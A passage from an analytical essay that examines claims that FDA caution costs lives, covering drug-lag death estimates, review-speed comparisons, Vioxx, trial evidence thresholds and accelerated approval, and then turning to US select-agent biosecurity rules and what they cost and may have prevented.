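| Williams | about 6 years | 17,000 | 100,000 |
| Lasagna | 7 years | 17,000 | 119,000 |

The last figure comes from Louis Lasagna, a prominent drug researcher at Tufts University, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*. The annual figures of 10,000 and 17,000 both supposedly come from the FDA's announcement about timolol, the first beta-blocker it approved for preventing second heart attacks. Gieringer took a range of 6,500 to 10,000 from press coverage at the time. Williams, writing 37 years later, attributes "up to 17,000" to the agency, then multiplies that upper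 limit as if it were the expected number.

The choice of annual figure explains less than a factor of three. Most of the difference comes from when the clock starts, and that depends on when anyone knew that the drugs worked. These are the main trials in people who had already had a heart attack:

| Results published | Drug | Died on the drug | Died on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Alprenolol | 7 of 114 | 14 of 116 |
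| 1975–77 | Practolol | 102 of 1,533 | 127 of 1,520 |
| 1980 | Propranolol | 28 of 355 | 27 of 365 |
| April 1981 | Timolol | 98 of 945 | 152 of 939 |
| 1981–82 | Propranolol | 138 of 1,916 | 188 of 1,921 |

The 1974 trial was promising but very small. The practolol result was better evidence, though for deaths from all causes it fell just short of statistical significance. The Norwegian timolol trial was the first large, clear success. The FDA approved timolol for this use seven months later, in November 1981.

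The popular versions start counting deaths before the decisive trial had finished. Three years before the approval, the Norwegian patients were still taking their pills. Anyone who thinks 30,000 or 100,000 people died waiting must believe that the FDA should have acted on the earlier, weaker trials and assumed that what held for practolol held for its chemical relatives. That position is defensible, and Wardell held something like it at the time, but it is an objection to the standard of evidence, and the 1980 propranolol trial shows why a careful person might have hesitated.

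Practolol is an awkward choice for Wardell's estimate because its maker never submitted it to the FDA. The trial found 1.7 fewer deaths for every 100 patients treated. To save 10,000 lives a year at that rate, doctors would have had to treat about 590,000 people, and Kazman's figures imply that only about 640,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack long enough to leave hospital. Practolol was withdrawn because of injuries that emerged only after 250,000 patient-years of use, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 British claims over them.

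Propranolol had been on the American market for other heart conditions since 1968, so any doctor could have prescribed it off-label to a heart attack survivor. Gieringer admits this in a footnote but says doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Klein and Tabarrok, who also blame the FDA for tens of thousands of beta-blocker deaths, argue that off-label prescribing is routine and that doctors learn of new uses years before the FDA recognises them. The two arguments weaken each other. If off-label prescribing works as well as Klein and Tabarrok say, many survivors could have had propranolol in the 1970s, and if few did, one likely reason is that their doctors weren't convinced of its benefit either.

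The critics' stronger argument is that the FDA's hold on new beta-blockers over tumours in animals delayed research, an effect that the totals in the table don't capture. Nelson and Weiner debated the hold in 1974. Donald Kennedy, a later commissioner, said that it had spared patients "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". Wardell answered that it had set American heart research back about seven years, as scientists re-examined settled questions while researchers elsewhere moved on to preventing deaths. Without the hold, somebody might have run a large American trial in the mid-1970s and reported before the Norwegians did.

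Nobody knows what such a trial would have found, and another case in Wardell's article shows how risky it is to guess. In 1969, an FDA reviewer kept the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents deaths in people who have had a heart attack. The National Institutes of Health later paid for a trial, and Wardell wrote in 1979 that if it confirmed the suspected benefit, the cost of the lost years would prove "extremely high". In the results, published in 1980, 10.8% of patients on aspirin had died, compared with 9.7% of those on placebo, among 4,524 patients in total. Far bigger trials later in the 1980s established that aspirin does save lives after a heart attack. An estimate of the deaths caused by the delay in testing aspirin would therefore have been zero in 1980 and many thousands a decade later.

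### Counting from the review period

Kazman counted only deaths that occurred while the FDA was reviewing a finished application, to avoid arguments about counterfactual trials and foreign approvals. His main example is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the manufacturer reported that the drug was 94% effective. The review took nine and a half months, so Kazman estimated that the delay caused 8,000 to 15,000 deaths.

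Kazman anticipated the objection that few patients take a new drug in its first months. He replied that whatever level of use a drug eventually reaches, it would have reached that level nine and a half months sooner without the delay. This is correct, but it means the calculation should multiply by the drug's eventual level of use, and Kazman multiplied by every patient at risk.

The 94% figure was for ulcers, most of which aren't fatal. When Fred Silverstein and colleagues tested misoprostol on 8,843 arthritis patients in 1995, it reduced serious complications, such as bleeding, by about 40%. Using that figure in Kazman's calculation lowers his range to between 3,000 and 6,000 deaths, still assuming that every patient takes the drug.

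A 2017 essay on Econlib reported Kazman's 8,000 to 15,000 as deaths *per year* and multiplied it by the three years or so that misoprostol had been on sale abroad. It blamed the FDA for 20,000 to 50,000 deaths, although the FDA had no application to approve for most of that time.

Kazman made a similar calculation for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks. Of 700,000 patients in hospital each year, 9% died, and the drug cut deaths by 18%, which gives about 11,000 lives saved a year and 22,000 over a two-year review. The 18% matches the result of an Italian trial of patients who reached hospital within 12 hours of their first symptoms. Kazman applied it to all 700,000 patients, but in that trial the drug did little or nothing for people treated after more than six hours. The trial was published in early 1986, some months after the two-year period had started.

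The crudest counts ignore how well the drug worked. Cato's handbook says that 25,000 Americans died of kidney cancer in the three and a half years the FDA took to approve interleukin-2. That is roughly everyone who died of the disease in that time, but the drug shrank tumours in about one patient in seven, and its side effects killed about one in 25.

### Covid-19 vaccines and tests

During the pandemic, critics could count deaths day by day while the FDA reviewed a vaccine. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020. The agency's outside advisers met on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, nine days after Britain. In a Marginal Revolution post, Tabarrok repeated his claim, tweeted that December, that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid since Pfizer applied.

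Most of those people had caught the virus too early for a vaccine on 20 November to save them, because Covid usually takes weeks to kill and a first dose takes more than a week to protect anyone. The review caused deaths later, among people who would have been vaccinated three weeks sooner without it. The number of these deaths could be smaller or larger than Tabarrok's figure, depending on how many doses Pfizer had ready, because supply limited vaccination for months afterwards.

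The three weeks also leave out an earlier delay. In October 2020, the FDA had told companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying. That requirement helped determine when Pfizer applied, and critics could reasonably count some of that time.

In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the University of Chicago economist Casey Mulligan applied Peltzman's approach to the Covid-19 vaccines. According to a summary by the university's Becker Friedman Institute, he found that a half-year delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars. That shows how valuable each month was, but not that the FDA wasted six of them, because the large trials hadn't begun half a year before the authorisation.

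Even the lives that the vaccines saved are hard to count. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million if Covid deaths missing from official statistics are included. *COVID Vaccines Saved More Than 2.5 Million Lives, Mostly Seniors* (Thompson, 2025) describes a newer analysis that found about 2.5 million deaths prevented up to October 2024, one for every 5,400 doses. Any estimate of the deaths caused by a few weeks' delay has to start from one of these totals, which differ at least fivefold.

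The delay in testing was probably worse, but the deaths it caused are harder to estimate. In February 2020, American laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation to use their own Covid tests, while the official test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was giving unreliable results. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. It authorised the first home test that people could buy without a prescription on 15 December 2020, before Germany approved its first such tests in February 2021. But cheap tests were in German supermarkets within weeks of approval, when they were still scarce and expensive in the United States.

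In his post, Tabarrok did not estimate how many lives the tests could have saved. Doing so would require guessing how many people would have tested themselves, how many of those who tested positive would have stayed home, and how many infections that would have prevented. Errors in these guesses would compound, because each prevented infection also prevents the later infections it would have caused.

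### What a count needs

A usable estimate can be written as

*net deaths from delay* = *D* × *N* × *u* × *e* − *H*,

where *D* is the avoidable delay in years, *N* is the number of patients a year who could benefit, *u* is the share who would actually take the drug, *e* is the number of deaths prevented per patient treated, and *H* is the number of people whom the same delay saved from bad drugs.

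For beta-blockers, the timolol trial gives an *e* of 0.058, so the FDA's upper figure of 10,000 lives a year implies about 170,000 patients a year on the drug (*N* × *u*). With the larger propranolol trial's *e* of 0.026, the same number of patients gives about 4,400 lives a year. Doctors may also have prescribed the drugs to fewer people. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found in 1997 that only 21% of eligible older patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992, years after approval. If half as many patients took the drug as the FDA's figure implies, it would save about 2,200 lives a year. A seven-month delay would then have led to about 1,300 deaths, and a seven-year delay to about 15,000.

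Critics usually leave *H* out or assume that it is small. Klein and Tabarrok, in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, accept that faster approval might cause "perhaps hundreds" of extra deaths, compared with thousands of lives saved. Their figures are only an illustration, but heart drugs show how large *H* can get. The trial of encainide and flecainide found nearly five extra deaths per 100 patients treated. At that rate, if 170,000 people a year had taken the drugs, about 8,000 of them would have died from it each year, which would cancel most of even the FDA's highest estimate for beta-blockers.

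How much *H* grows depends on what a reform cuts. If the FDA stops leaving finished applications in a queue, a bad drug arrives earlier, but doctors may also discover the problem earlier, and the total harm may hardly change. If the FDA asks for fewer or shorter trials, it will approve some drugs that fuller testing would have stopped. It is therefore much easier to show that shortening queues would save lives on balance than that cutting trials would. Gieringer derived his figure of 120,000 from review times alone, so it is evidence about queues rather than trials.

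## Is the FDA in fact too cautious?

The complaint that the FDA reviews drugs slowly is out of date. It now decides on new drugs about as quickly as any large regulator, and most drugs approved in several countries reach Americans first. It is harder to judge how much evidence the agency should demand, because the right amount depends on the disease. Some of its worst mistakes since the 1990s have been approvals.

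### Does the United States still lag?

*Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Aminawung and colleagues, 2012) used public records of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 to compare review times at the FDA and its European and Canadian counterparts. The FDA had the shortest median review time (The Scientist, *US Drug Approvals Top Canada, Europe*), even though it sent more applications back for another round. Among drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached American patients first. The share was 86% for drugs approved in both the United States and Canada, Downing told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In the 1960s and 1970s, Wardell had found Britain ahead of the United States.

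A newer comparison that RAPS reported adds Japan and Australia. The table converts Downing's figures from days to months. The two studies cover different sets of drugs, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Regulator | Median review, 2001–2010 | Median review, newer study |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | not studied | 9.2 months |
| United States | 10.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Canada | 12.9 months | 11.4 months |
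| Australia | not studied | 11.6 months |
| Europe | 12.0 months | 14.1 months |

*Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an analysis of 2015 to 2024 in which Japan also had the shortest reviews. Most companies in the analysis applied to the FDA before any other regulator.

The FDA's speed explains only part of why Americans get drugs first. The newer study traced most of the difference in availability to when and where companies applied, not to how long regulators took. Companies tended to apply earlier for higher-priced drugs, and American prices are unusually high. Companies also skipped other countries more often when a drug was not much of an advance, so some of the American lead consists of drugs that offer patients little added benefit. They submitted 98% of the drugs with moderate or high therapeutic value to the European regulator, but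 only 81% of the rest. In Canada the shares were 94% and 63%.

All these comparisons start when a company files its application, so they show that the FDA reviews applications quickly, but not whether it requires too many years of trials beforehand.

### What faster reviews were worth

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is the closest thing to an experiment on FDA delay. In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, now ten months for most drugs and six for "priority" drugs that promise a significant improvement. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The law shortened reviews without lowering the formal standard of proof. It is an imperfect experiment because it covered every new drug at once, leaving no comparison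 group.

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster access was worth $7–11 billion to drug companies and $7–20 billion to patients. They expressed the total as the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Those figures match a rate of $100,000 per year of life, so between a third and a half of the years represent company profits. The patients' share alone would be 70,000 to 200,000 years.

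Philipson's team then made a worst-case assumption about safety, attributing to the law all the harm from the nine drugs that had come to market under it and later been withdrawn. That harm came to about 56,000 life-years, well below the gain. But they estimated it from reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Such reports can miss harm, because few people report a heart attack in an elderly patient as a possible side effect of an arthritis pill.

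### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, was the most important of those drugs. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. In 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that September.

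David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, estimated with colleagues that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The Mercatus Center, a think tank usually critical of regulation, quotes him calling it the "single greatest drug safety catastrophe in the history of this country". If 44% of the cases were fatal, as his team estimated, the drug killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. Gieringer's highest estimate of deaths from the delay of beta-blockers is similar, at 45,000 to 70,000.

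Graham's total was also a calculation, and a senior FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed it, saying "These are not real deaths". Defenders of the agency could make the same objection to the invisible graveyard. The victims of Vioxx, like those of encainide, were about as hard to see as the victims of a delay.

Philipson's team assumed that each fatal heart attack took 16 years of life. Combined with Graham's figures, that would put the loss from Vioxx alone at 630,000 to a million life-years, two to three times the team's highest estimate of the law's benefit. This would reverse Philipson's conclusion only if the law were responsible for much of that loss, and the FDA might well have approved Vioxx under the old system. The application didn't contain the trial that exposed the danger, so a reviewer with another year to read it still wouldn't have had that trial.

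It is fairer to attribute to the law only the harm from Vioxx's extra time on the market. If the law put Vioxx on sale a year earlier, it was responsible for roughly a fifth of the drug's five years and four months of use. Assuming the harm was spread evenly over that period, the law's share is 120,000 to 190,000 life-years lost, close to the low end of Philipson's estimate of the total gain. The law may still have done more good than harm, but Vioxx alone is enough to put that in doubt.

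### Did the FDA rush?

In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson compared the serious adverse reactions reported for drugs that received faster and slower reviews, using drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. She adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, how novel it was and how sick its patients were. Drugs with faster reviews had more serious reactions, including 11% more reported deaths for the speed-up she modelled. User fees made little difference once she accounted for review speed, which counts against the theory that the FDA went easy on companies because they were paying.

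Other evidence is more reassuring. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the FDA and companies withdrew about the same proportion of new drugs after the 1992 law as before it. Withdrawals are rare, though, so a moderate change would be hard to detect.

Olson also found a benefit of the old drug lag. In *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (2013), drugs that had been sold abroad for longer before reaching the United States caused fewer problems for Americans. Patients in other countries had unintentionally tested the drugs for them. Now that companies launch in the United States first, Americans do more of this testing.

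In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs that the FDA rushed approvals near its deadlines. They compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and checked which ones later got a "black box" warning (the most serious kind the FDA requires) or left the market for safety reasons. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of the 88 deadline drugs had one of these problems, against 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed many more.

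Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few cases would change the gap substantially. Carpenter and three other researchers extended the analysis in 2012 and found that approvals clustered before deadlines. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still in review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the law. The researchers also reported that deadline drugs had more than three times the odds of a new black box warning and nearly seven times the odds of withdrawal.

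In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety finding. They wrote that Carpenter's team had omitted obvious confounding variables and made errors in the data. After correcting both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so the agency was in part defending itself. Their criticism does not refute the bunching, and the dispute is about whether it hurt anyone.

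A 2017 study by Downing and others gives Carpenter some support. It found that about a third of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a serious safety problem, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?* Drugs approved near a deadline had nearly twice the rate of problems, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. This is probably because straightforward applications get through quickly and difficult ones take until close to the deadline, in which case fast review doesn't itself cause the safety problems.

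Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn. Most of the problems led to a warning, and a drug that needs one can still be worth having.

### How much proof should a trial give?

A regulator can also be less cautious by accepting weaker evidence. Drug trials usually apply the same 2.5% limit on false positives whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do patients the least harm. Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard" post commented on this paper and took its title.

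Their model starts with a drug that either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, with a 50% chance of each. It then puts a cost on each mistake, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death:

- Approving a useless drug costs each patient *c*₁ = 0.07, estimated from national data on harm from medical treatment.
- Rejecting a working drug costs each patient *c*₂, the severity of the disease. This is the number of deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.
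- The trial has costs too. Patients in it may take a useless drug, and every extra patient delays a working drug for everyone else.

The model finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. A trial's score is its measured benefit divided by the margin of error (the standard error). A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a working one scores *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. For a given size, the best pass mark is

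*d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the scores expected from a useless drug and a working one. The pass mark is lower for more severe diseases.

For pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ is 0.71, about ten times *c*₁. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.83. The pass mark starts at half of *d*, or 1.42, and the severity of the disease lowers it by about 0.8, to roughly 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. At that mark, a useless drug would pass 27.9% of the time, and a working one would fail only about 1% of the time.

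Prostate cancer has a *c*₂ of 0.05, slightly below the cost of side effects. The best trial is more than twice as large, its pass mark is 2.25, and only 1.2% of useless drugs would get through. These are some of the paper's other results:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
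| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The best limit was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied, but all 25 were among the leading causes of early death, so the model was bound to produce looser limits for most of them. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), the published version, gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

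The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the drug has an even chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that if the chance is 60%, the best limit rises to 51.2%, which means approving a drug that did no better than placebo in its trial. If the chance is 30%, the paper's equations give a limit of about 11%.

The other is that rejecting a working drug harms patients by the full severity of the disease, as if the drug were a cure. Few cancer drugs come close to being cures. Erlotinib, which the FDA approved for pancreatic cancer in 2005, raised median survival from 5.9 months to 6.2. If a working drug relieves a tenth of the disease's burden, the equations give a limit of about 3.6%. With a 30% chance of success as well, the limit is 2.4%, almost exactly the conventional standard.

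After these changes, there is still a case for setting different limits for different diseases, but not for a limit of 28%. The same method can also give a low limit when it reflects patients' own priorities, as it did for a heart-failure device, where costs based on patients' attitudes to risk led to a limit of 3.2%.

The FDA's standard also varies from drug to drug. It has often approved cancer drugs based on trials with no comparison group. For other drugs, it traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts, which is a far stricter limit than the one the paper criticizes.

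### Approving first and testing later

Since 1992, the FDA has offered "accelerated approval" for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts argue in *The Proper Role of the FDA* for going further. They say that doctors and patients can judge outcomes better once a drug is in use, and that the FDA should stop trying to predict them.

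Accelerated approval is a real-world version of the "approve now, withdraw later" strategy in the earlier example of option value. In that example, the FDA withdrew a bad drug after exactly a year, and the strategy came out slightly ahead of waiting for the trial. With the same numbers, waiting is better if withdrawal takes longer than 18 months.

In practice it can take much longer. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. In a 2024 paper, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. The FDA had nonetheless converted 63% to regular approval, often accepting other measures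 such as the time before a tumour grew. Some of the unproven drugs may well work, but the evidence that was supposed to confirm the early approvals often never came.

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. After analyzing more data, it found that high-dose patients in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the positive trial was adequate evidence of effectiveness.

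The FDA approved aducanumab the following June because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this would probably slow the disease. Three advisers resigned, including Kesselheim. About 40% of patients on the high dose had shown swelling or small bleeds on brain scans, mostly without symptoms. Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, few people took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

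Later evidence gave some support to the FDA's bet on amyloid. In 2022, a trial of a related drug, lecanemab, found that it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, although the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale. But aducanumab's confirmatory trial was never completed, so nobody knows whether the drug helped the patients who took it.

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the agency always prefers delay. Its advisory committee had voted against the drug, and the FDA could easily have defended a refusal. But Alzheimer's has millions of patients and few treatments, and the Alzheimer's Association, a well-organised charity, publicly pressed for approval. In late 2022, Congress responded to cases like this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by making it easier to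 withdraw approval.

### 2025 and 2026

Recent changes at the FDA could both slow and speed up approvals. In April 2025, the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. Officials said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but many of the reviewers' support staff left. In June, the new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would shorten some reviews to one or two months. In February 2026, he and Vinay Prasad, who ran the division for vaccines and gene therapies, wrote that one strong trial, with supporting evidence, would replace two as the default requirement for approval.

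The FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which let companies combine a trial's results with what was known beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, welcomes the FDA's description of that earlier knowledge as information instead of subjective belief. That information could provide better-informed odds than the even ones in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, though the FDA would still have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

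The FDA treated vaccines more strictly. In May 2025, Makary and Prasad said that the agency would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid-19 boosters for healthy people under 65. There is a reasonable argument for this, since healthy younger adults gain less from a booster than elderly people do, but many vaccine experts thought the demand excessive. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, objecting to the comparison vaccine Moderna had used in older people. It agreed to a review about a week after Moderna publicized the refusal.

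Publicity can affect FDA decisions. In July 2025, the FDA rejected Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma because its main trial had no comparison group, although about a third of patients had responded. After oncologists protested, the agency agreed to reconsider.

The same month, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Two boys who had received it had died of liver failure, as had an adult in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. The FDA had approved Elevidys in 2023 despite its own reviewers' doubts. Sarepta at first refused, and families and political activists attacked Prasad. Within two weeks, the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, and Prasad left the agency. He returned in August, and in November the FDA restricted the therapy to patients who can walk and added a black box warning.

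Decisions like these don't fit a constant bias towards delay. Families of children with a fatal disease, and companies willing to fight in public, have won approvals on evidence that FDA reviewers thought too weak. Heart attack survivors in the 1970s mounted no comparable campaign for beta-blockers, which prevent heart attacks. In terms of the earlier model, officials give more weight to lost benefits (*v*) when patients organise, and less weight to a drug's harms (*w*) when those harms look like ordinary illness. The FDA can therefore be too strict with beta-blockers and still be too lenient with a drug that causes heart attacks.

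## Have rules on dangerous biological research shown the same bias?

Rules on dangerous pathogens restrict research instead of a finished product, so they resemble an AI developer's limits on hazardous knowledge more closely than drug approval does. They also make the harm from caution harder to see. When a patient dies waiting for a drug, the drug is known, but when a rule stops an experiment, nobody knows what the experiment would have found. The loss is therefore closer to drug loss than to drug lag.

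The United States controls who may hold certain pathogens, and it has twice stopped paying for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Critics have complained for longer about delays caused by ethics boards, which review research on people, and have tried to count the deaths these delays cause.

### Rules that followed incidents

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to the white supremacist Aryan Nations, used a faked letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law prevented him from owning them. Stephen Morse recounts in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that the collection's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery, and that police found the unopened vials in his car's glove compartment. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the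 committee that designed the first rules on "select agents", the government's name for pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm.

Most of the later tightening also followed an incident:

| Incident | What the government then required |
|---|---|
| Harris orders plague bacteria, 1995 | Laboratories must register before shipping or receiving select agents (1997) |
| Anthrax letters infect 22 people and kill five, 2001 | Anyone holding select agents must register and pass a records check |
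| The FBI blames an Army scientist for the letters; a Texas A&M University researcher without approval catches brucellosis in a laboratory | Extra security and ongoing checks on staff for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1 (2012) |
| Military laboratories turn out to have shipped live anthrax by mistake, 2015 | Laboratories must prove that their methods of killing an agent work (2017) |

The FDA's critics would expect this pattern of rules following incidents that reporters can cover, but the incidents also exposed gaps in the existing rules. In 2001 the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain of anthrax used in that year's letter attacks. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that hadn't shipped or received the bacteria since 1997 had never needed to register.

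### What the rules cost

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure the effect of the post-2001 laws. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola and compared the counts with US research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent.

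| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, and dividing out that rise gives a fairer estimate of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

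The field nevertheless grew. Funding and the number of papers rose, new researchers arrived, and the work spread to more institutions. A larger share of newcomers also left, which didn't happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola but fell in anthrax studies that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least.

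The study can't show how much of the extra cost came from the rules, because its funding figures don't match particular grants to particular papers. Biodefence spending at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases also rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. A field that grows so quickly has to build laboratories and train people before it can publish, so it would probably have produced fewer papers per dollar under any rules. Morse adds that animal experiments in high-security laboratories had become more expensive and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. He had helped to design the rules he was defending, but these objections are reasonable.

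Scientists could see that the rules slowed their work, and they complained about it. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, who said that clearance to enter the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months to start training. Hensley also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, because the sample was in Germany.

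For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at affected institutions. Many academic, public health and veterinary laboratories had given up their registration, partly because of the cost of security. Checks on one person with access to Tier 1 agents could cost more than $2,000. A university could limit this cost by giving only a few people access, but in public health laboratories nearly all the staff often share the secure rooms. The rules therefore discouraged some of the laboratories that might be first to recognise an attack. Berger's team found almost no figures on how this affected research or preparedness, so nobody can say how much protection the country lost.

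Few researchers wanted to abolish the rules. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said that the government should regulate select agents, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The survey probably overstates support, because it covered only scientists still working with select agents and left out those who had quit over the rules.

The government did respond to complaints. An advisory board reported in 2009 that identical rules for every agent were obstructing work on the less dangerous ones, and President Obama ordered a tiered system in 2010. Luiggi's *Newly blacklisted pathogens* reports that the resulting plan imposed stricter security on 11 pathogens and removed some red tape for the rest. *Trimming tiers* notes that the top tier has changed only twice since then, both times to add something, and that there are no public criteria for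 removing an agent from it. Agents below the top tier are sometimes removed from the list. For example, the fungus *Coccidioides immitis* was a select agent in the 2000s but was off the list by 2015.

### What the rules may have prevented

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or accidentally released select agents and no reports of theft. The only confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments was a package of *Coccidioides*, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. The lack of reported thefts could mean that the rules worked or that very few people wanted to steal these agents, and no comparable records exist from before the rules to help distinguish the two.

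The reports would also miss the theft that the FBI thinks happened in 2001. Its suspect, Bruce Ivins, had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory for decades and had legitimate access to anthrax. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A scientist in his position can grow extra bacteria and take them home without leaving a gap in the inventory. The kind of records check that Congress required in 2002 covers things like criminal convictions, and would probably have cleared him. The 2012 checks on a person's behaviour and history are more relevant. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded that their contents should have kept him out of the laboratory.

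Sceptics reply that an attacker doesn't need a laboratory's stock. Morse accepts their point that someone with microbiological training can isolate many select agents, including anthrax, from nature. The rules do most to restrict access to pathogens such as smallpox that no longer circulate. For other pathogens, the rules' value depends on how much harder it is to find a dangerous strain in nature than to steal one.

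Accidents are easier to document. The law professor Michael Greenberger listed several in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, including the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease from the Pirbright site in England to nearby farms. In 2004, researchers infected with SARS at a laboratory in Beijing passed it to other people, one of whom died. These cases show that dangerous pathogens escape, but not how many escapes the American rules have prevented.

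### Two pauses on gain-of-function research

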